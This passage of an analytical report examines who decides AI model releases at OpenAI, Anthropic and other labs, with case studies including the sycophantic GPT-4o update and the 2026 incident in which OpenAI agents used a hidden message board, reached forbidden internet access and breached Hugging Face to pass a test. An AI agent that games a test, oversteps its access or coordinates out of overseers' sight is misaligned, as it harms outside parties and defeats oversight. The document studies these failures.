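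The group's most useful power is probably classification, since a label can limit a chief executive's options, as the label "mobile" limited President Kennedy's. If the group finds that a model is Critical, OpenAI's rules call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The chief executive could still overrule the group, but would have to do so against a written finding, a summary of which employees can request.

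The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors sits above leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This amounts to a veto, but OpenAI does not need the committee's approval before a launch, so the directors can stop one only if they learn of a problem in time and choose to act. After a launch, they could withdraw a model from ChatGPT but could not undo what people had already done with it.

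OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach, and the new document refers readers to it for details of who decides. The new document places the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It also makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes, but doesn't specify whether they could stop a release.

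### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI once had a body with more formal power, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Representatives of both companies sat on the board, and neither company was supposed to deploy a model above an agreed level of capability without the board's approval. OpenAI's directors and executives later disagreed about what the board had approved.

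The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, created the Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI, 2023). The group now does the reviewing, and the joint board has no role in either of OpenAI's current frameworks. The group has a broader remit than the board had, because it also approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the tests are based. But it only makes recommendations, and all its members answer to the person who makes the decision, whereas a release required the joint board's approval and some of the board's members answered to a different company.

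### What happened when OpenAI slowed Astra

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development work over safety for the first time. Two events led to the slowdown. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026),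 which suggests that the delay was the company's own decision.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had restarted a large run, confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model on September 3 (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first announcement.

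OpenAI wrote "we" throughout these four announcements and did not say that the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board had decided anything. The case is good evidence that a threshold written down in advance can slow a release, but much weaker evidence about who has power, because we can't tell whether the group's recommendation decided the outcome or whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, would have waited anyway. Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

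On a plain reading, OpenAI also did less than its written rule required. The rule says to halt further development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards have been specified, but OpenAI halted only some of the work. OpenAI could reply, perhaps fairly, that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had specified safeguards by the time it confirmed that level. But it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, eleven days after the finding about Astra. The people who interpret the rules gain power when the rules are still unfinished at the time they apply.

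Some employees gained the power to stop work. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the safety, security and research teams respond to any automated alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes "blocking" alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended before staff can use it widely. These powers apply to training and internal use, where a pause wastes computing time and annoys researchers, and nobody below the chief executive has a comparable power over a launch.

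### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model can go ahead. The officer is an employee whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy. Before the two decide, staff write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and other experts inside the company comment on them. The officer at that time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. A founder is harder to ignore or dismiss than a committee member on a one-year term, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

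If both must agree, either can veto a model's release from within the company's management. OpenAI has no equivalent. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 around regular risk reports, so the details may have changed.

The board of directors approves changes to the policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the officer had to inform the board before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, but they did not need its consent. The board could still intervene, since it can replace the chief executive.

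They also had to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep investors' interests from overriding its public mission. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the board consults it about changes to the policy, but the Trust cannot veto a particular release. If the trustees objected to one, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Replacing them would probably take longer than a launch, so it would mainly affect decisions about later models.

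In August 2026, Anthropic judged for itself whether its most capable models needed a pause, as OpenAI did with Astra. According to Axios, Anthropic published a 186-page report and concluded that it did not need to pause the models as long as it followed the safeguards the report described.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other three companies have published less about individual roles. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that has reached a danger threshold can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An earlier version of the framework named several such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council. The governance body appears to have a veto, but outsiders can't tell how independent it is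 without knowing who appoints it and who can overrule it.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The decision matters more when Meta publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, executives responsible for AI governance, or people they designate, decide whether a high-risk model can go ahead.

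The table follows each lab's own rules. The entries for every lab except OpenAI rest mainly on documents from 2025.

| Lab | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Known use of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own staff and some outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board of directors | Delayed parts of Astra's development and release in 2026 |
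| Anthropic | Its own staff and some outside testers | Staff who write and review the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its authority over the chief executive | Judged in August 2026 that no pause was required |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff and some outside testers | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified | None known |
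| Meta | Its own staff and some outside testers | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Not specified | None known |
| Microsoft | Its own staff and some outside testers | Staff who assess the risk | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their designees | Not specified | None known |

Even the column on testing is less certain than it looks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organizations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

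### What the documents leave open

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies who sets the launch date or how many days the Safety Advisory Group must have to read a report. Tests have to come before a release, but a product team could announce a date first and leave the testers whatever time remains. OpenAI said it relied on automated tests partly because it now released models more often and needed tests that could keep up. This is sensible, but it means the release schedule helped determine the kind of testing.

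The rules on internal deployment are patchy. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to an AI agent that OpenAI uses only internally if the agent is a substantial advance on earlier systems. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The Astra safeguards went further, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections. In late September, OpenAI was still drafting rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but does not yet make this a settled procedure.

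OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not give a number for the risk that may remain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, called the framework clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, and objected that without a stated level of assurance it was not much of a commitment. Two honest people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the safeguards meet the standard, and the outcome would then depend on which of them has the authority to decide.

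### Which predictions the rules make likely

OpenAI's rules make it likely, by design, that the company will handle a release much like the previous one (Prediction 2). A new model needs the full review only if it could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Reusing existing safeguards saves work and is often right, but it depends on someone noticing when a new model differs in a way the old report does not cover.

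Support for Prediction 3, that evidence with no place in the procedure changes nothing, is more mixed. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is measurable and meets several other conditions, and in 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework*. The flattery that led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update falls outside all three tracked categories. But the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, not just test scores, and any employee can report a suspected violation of the rules. The procedure therefore leaves room for informal warnings about tracked dangers.

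Prediction 6 could easily hold under OpenAI's rules, because the group that studies the evidence does not make the decision. But the rules do not show that it does hold, since a chief executive who always followed the group's advice would make the same decisions as a group with a veto. Cases in which leadership went against the advice would be more informative, whether it released a model when the group advised waiting or waited when the group saw no need to. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders would probably learn of such a case only from an employee.

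Even then, a decision that followed the chief executive's wishes could be due to either the right to approve releases or sheer determination, since the most determined person also holds that right. Anthropic's arrangement would be a better test. If its chief executive wanted to release a model and the Responsible Scaling Officer refused, the outcome would show whether the officer's formal power could constrain a determined chief executive.

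## Do standard launch procedures explain releases that later went wrong?

OpenAI's rules leave room for informal warnings, but outsiders can learn how much those warnings count only from actual releases. Four cases from 2024 and 2025 are documented well enough to test Prediction 2, that a lab handles a release much like the previous one, and Prediction 3, that evidence with no place in the procedure does not change the decision. In each case, a simpler explanation is that the lab knew the risk and accepted it.

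The same decision can fit both explanations. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner differed from the tanker in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Relying on the tanker's record looks like a habit of reusing old evidence, but Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) attribute it to business pressure in *Unsafe at any AUC*.

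To tell the explanations apart, we need to know what the decision-makers had heard beforehand. If they understood a specific danger and went ahead, they accepted the risk. If they heard only that a colleague was uneasy, because nobody had a test for the problem, the procedure had already made the danger look small.

### The flattering update of April 2025

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and reviewed that model. OpenAI described the review process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the failed update. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. The table lists the checks in OpenAI's order.

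| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding and chat, along with personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert testers, known as "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles, in the judgment of experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
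| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm, plus the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and unknown problems | OpenAI runs these only for frontier models or risky new products, and reported no result |
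| A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI calls only its safety evaluations "blocking", meaning a bad result stops the launch. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published principles discouraged the behavior and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

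The two accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers warned their colleagues. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the new version felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees also said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If these employees are right, the testers knew fairly well what was wrong.

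The accounts also differ on the order of the checks. The journalists place the vibe check after the A/B tests, which would mean that the testers were objecting to a version that had already won those tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By that spring, users' return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

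OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of what it called its testers' "subjective flags." It launched the update because users had responded well in A/B tests. But people often like being flattered, so the users' response could not show whether the testers were right. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train this update. The A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings, so the training had pushed the model toward answers that would do well in those tests.

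A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good A/B test result can mislead. Suppose that after hearing from the testers, a manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the update flatters users. A flattering update has an 80 percent chance of doing well in the A/B test, and a sound one has 60 percent. After a good result, the probability of flattery is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 25 percent. The result should make the manager slightly more suspicious, but OpenAI took its own good result as a reason to go ahead.

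OpenAI judged early on that each change to the training had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Industrial accidents often follow this pattern, and Kroll and colleagues stress that a system can fail even when every component meets its specification.

This case supports Prediction 2. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", did not announce it in advance and relied on its usual checks, even though it had changed how it trained the model. Many people were also now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had seen less of a year earlier. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million. The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI described its usual checks only after the launch, so nobody could have compared them beforehand with the checklist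 for an earlier update.

Prediction 3 needs to be corrected to cover evidence that the procedure includes but that cannot block a launch. The vibe check was a regular step, and the people who decided heard about the testers' unease. But a bad vibe check could not stop a launch the way a failed safety evaluation could.

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Staff had discussed the problem for some time. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that engineers kept relying on users' preferences to train updates despite earlier warnings from some staff. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a burst of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into them.

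Nobody has publicly identified who argued for the launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update and had made usage metrics central to the product, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that he overruled the testers. They write only that performance metrics "won out over vibes". In its review, OpenAI refers to those who made the decision as "we".

On balance, routines are the better-supported explanation of the launch. OpenAI accepted a risk but seems to have greatly underestimated it, because its tests had measured the update's benefits and not its main fault. After finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It would have had less reason to retreat so quickly if it had knowingly chosen flattery to increase usage, although the public ridicule also made HH hard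 to defend.

Knowing acceptance better explains OpenAI's next decision, because this time the company understood the fault. It went back to a version from late March, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG anyway because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier ones.

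OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was based on judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These reforms fit Prediction 4, that procedures change sharply after a visible failure, because they addressed the mishap that had just occurred and allowed judgment-based evidence to stop a release.

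Much of this account depends on OpenAI's own review, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared to "a good outage postmortem". Such reviews tend to attribute failures to routines. The employees who spoke to the New York Times had less reason to blame the procedure, but they also described a team that had misgivings and no test result to support them.

### A week of testing in May 2024

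OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for the original GPT-4o. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some members of the safety team felt pushed to hurry through a new set of tests to meet it. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months before. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. The testers then completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from staff, and one of the three people said "we basically failed at the process."

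OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests but agreed the schedule had been squeezed. He had foreseen the problem in April and gone to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

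The compressed schedule did not affect every kind of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March until late June. Some of this testing took place after the May launch, but OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

In this case, the record suggests that the leaders knowingly accepted the risk. They knew in April that time would be short, and they prepared for a bad result instead of moving the date. A company acting only out of habit would not have arranged a fallback. Staff expected the model to pass, and the fallback made the risk more reasonable, provided that a week of tests could detect a serious problem.

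The case is a poor test of Prediction 2 because no major release had yet gone through the new framework, so there was no earlier one to copy. It does not support Prediction 3 either, because the complaint was about time, and nobody has reported that testers found something they had no way to submit. The release date did not change although staff objected to the rushed testing, which fits the bargaining explanation better than the routines explanation.

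The preparedness team concluded, "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Eleven months later, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the shorter periods reckless.

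OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One complaint in the report was that OpenAI had promised to give models extra training in skills such as making biological weapons, to find out how dangerous they could become in the wrong hands, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Another was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee considered this bad practice, while OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that automated tests had made testing more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

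Heidecke's point is fair, because an automated test can do in a day what once took people weeks. But some dangers still take time to find, and automation does not help with a test the company has not run.

A week may since have become normal for some testers. SecureBio, an outside organization that tests what models know about biology, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Testing as a whole may have taken longer, since SecureBio did only part of it. But its week of access suggests how the two explanations could both be right at different times. A company's leaders could knowingly accept a short test once, see nothing terrible happen, and then make the short test the schedule. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which she called a similar process at NASA the "normalization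 of deviance". OpenAI's sources gave a different reason for the shorter periods, the need to keep up with rivals, but both reasons could be true.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products, so they affected many releases at once. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them (Reuters, in Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*).

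Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous" and inconsistent with the company's policies. He did not explain how they had passed review, and nobody else has publicly established this.

An explanation based on routines would be that each department checked the document for its own kind of problem. Lawyers would look for illegal content, policy staff for conflicts with governments, and engineers for instructions that contractors could not apply. Everyone could then approve 200 pages without anyone asking whether a particular example was decent. Cyert and March described organizations that divide problems this way. The chief ethicist is a difficulty for this explanation, because the job presumably included asking that question.

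Habit may also have shaped the document. Meta has long had to decide which posts to allow on Facebook and Instagram, and the standards read like rules for that work, with fine distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable examples. They allowed a chatbot to write a racist argument on request, for instance, although they prohibited hate speech in general. They also allowed it to write a false story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content differs from producing it. The resemblance suggests that Meta's staff carried over habits from judging other people's posts, which would be a good example of Prediction 2, but no one has shown that they did.

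Several facts suggest that Meta knew what it was accepting. The standards permitted romantic conversation with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had deliberately chosen where to draw a line. They also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta in 2023 about the dangers of chatbots for minors, and he later complained in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* that the company had disregarded him.

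The record therefore suggests that the people who wrote the passages knowingly accepted the risk. It is much less clear what the people who approved them knew, and an outsider would need the comments on earlier drafts to find out. If those comments showed that a reviewer had questioned the examples and a manager had kept them, Meta would have accepted the risk as a company. The explanation based on routines would be stronger if the comments dealt only with other pages.

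Meta's response fits either view. It removed the passages about children, but Stone acknowledged that it had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta later changed its chatbots so that they avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

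Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for every significant public release more powerful than the existing frontier. It made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that when Fortune asked about the missing card, Google replied on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

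The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the card because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to collect feedback from a limited group, and would publish the card once the model was ready for full production. But days earlier, as TIME reported, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It said it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

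By Google's account, the label exempted the model from publication but not from testing. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes two possible reasons for the delay from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who was discussing the card Google eventually released. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have a policy of withholding results until a model was available to everyone. Google's statements support the second explanation, although outsiders could not check them at the time.

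Google's documents mostly appeared as the model's label changed, which is what we would expect if the label determined what Google published, regardless of how many people were using the model. Google was calling the model a "preview" when it published the first model card, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) deferred the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series became generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, likewise describes a practice of publishing technical reports only for models past the experimental stage. Google published a longer report in late June.

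The 17 pages on specific safety tests that Google added to the card on April 28, after weeks of criticism, do not fit this pattern. In them, Google reported "significant" improvements in abilities such as hacking, though not to a level it considered dangerous. Outside pressure may have sped up publication, although Google had already promised in the first card to report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

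The case supports Prediction 2, since Google applied its usual practice for experimental releases to a model that it called its most capable and gave to everyone. It also supports Prediction 3, because the audience was obviously large but its size seems not to have been a factor in the rule about publication. However, Google chose the "experimental" label itself and could have changed it when it opened the model to all free users.

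Routines therefore best explain why there was no model card on March 25, but they explain the following weeks less well. By April 2, Google knew that people were accusing it of breaking its promises, yet it left the model available for another two weeks without a card. It accepted a late document and some embarrassment, but nothing in the published tests suggests that it knowingly released a dangerous model.

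In August, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Under that definition, the report could not be postponed because of a model's label. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. The company told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

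OpenAI used a label in a similar way that spring, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which had a model card available on the day of its release later in 2025 (Willison, 2025).

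## Why did warnings fail to reach people who could act on them?

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, although engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The morning was close to freezing, and rubber takes longer to seal a joint when it is cold.

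The joint's design allowed for no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, found that gas had eroded one of them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan finds that their response settled into a sequence they repeated for four years:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
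2. They officially recorded that the risk was higher than they had expected.
3. They studied the damage and found that a ring could lose even more rubber and still seal.
4. They officially accepted the risk for the next flight.
5. The shuttle flew and came home.

The next time a ring came back with similar damage, the damage was within the range they had already accepted. If it was worse, they repeated the analysis and widened the range, so they came to tolerate the level of damage seen by 1985 gradually rather than through a single decision. In July 1985, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Vaughan stresses that these people were following the rules, which told them to document each anomaly and justify flying with it.

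Safe returns were weak evidence of safety, though they made each exception look sound. The shuttle completed 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident. If a fault destroyed one flight in 25 on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96<sup>24</sup>, or about 38 percent.

An obvious objection to this account is that engineers did warn their managers, and the managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his superiors six months before the launch that the joint could lead to deaths. On the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues recommended in a conference call that NASA not launch with the joint colder than 53°F, its temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Managers at Marshall attacked the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and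 put on his management hat, and four managers then approved the launch. This looks like bargaining, since people's positions mostly followed their jobs (Prediction 5) and those with approval rights won (Prediction 6).

Vaughan argues that the earlier exceptions had already weakened the engineers' case. The engineers had certified the joint as safe to fly many times, so the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to stop. NASA expected quantitative evidence, but Boisjoly could say only that cold was moving "away from goodness". One warm flight had also come back with damage, which made temperature look like a doubtful explanation. The senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument, because the managers at Marshall considered it settled at their level. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that dividing work into departments and ranks hides information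 even when nobody intends to.

Routines better explain why NASA kept flying a damaged joint for four years, while bargaining better explains why the last warning failed. But the engineers would have had more bargaining power if their own organization had not kept approving the joint for those four years.

### What people at OpenAI saw

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools, and intended most of them to work separately and without internet access. Some agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass. The agents' messages were mostly about 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no OpenAI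 model had solved before then.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both published by OpenAI on August 26, 2026, record when the company's staff noticed something was wrong.

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not disclosed |
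| June 27 | On-call responders | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the cybersecurity test and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Security responders | An outage of the shared service, and signs that someone or something had taken control of it | Took the service offline, removed the access and rebuilt it |
| July 17 | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected |
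| July 19 and 20 | Security responders | Unusual use of internal credentials, then credentials belonging to Hugging Face users | Stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

At least two groups therefore knew about the message board before July 5. Yet OpenAI writes that neither the board nor its significance was apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders had a broken service to repair. Their staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

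The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13. When Hugging Face announced it on July 16, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer". It linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, after an alert about its own systems led investigators to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

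### Why nobody put the pieces together

Warnings failed partly because no single team was responsible for the agents' behavior. OpenAI says that such behavior does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. Security staff have procedures for intruders and training researchers have procedures for models that cheat on tasks, but these agents were intruding in order to cheat. As at Pearl Harbor, different offices held different pieces of the information, and each seems to have done roughly what its own procedure required.

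This supports Prediction 3, that evidence with no place in the procedure does not change the decision. The alert of June 27 complicates the prediction, because it did have a place in the procedure. The people on call received it, traced it to the right source within the company, and let the test continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. One plausible reason is that models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so activity that would be alarming anywhere else could look like a sign that the test was working.

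OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these tests, though it was already using them to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors available in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make them better at catching this kind of behavior.

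Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy describes this case better than her idea of normalization of deviance. The decision of June 27 resembles the fourth step in her normalization sequence, but the rest of the case doesn't fit well. NASA's managers knew about the eroded rings and signed documents accepting them, whereas the OpenAI leaders who would have had to accept the risk apparently did not know it existed. Also, only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the breach, which is little time for an exception to become a standard.

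Bargaining could also have played a part. Someone may have wanted the tests finished quickly, or the team that saw the traffic in May may have raised it and lost an argument. The public record doesn't show whether either happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside inquiry, but it concerns the agents' actions, not their supervisors'. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the investigation that it covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, which came after the sighting in May, the alert in June and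 the repair on July 5.

Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's review of its own failure for an account of what people did, and such reviews tend to be biased toward explanations based on routines. The company also concedes slightly more in one of its two accounts than in the other. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account published the same day says they "should" have.

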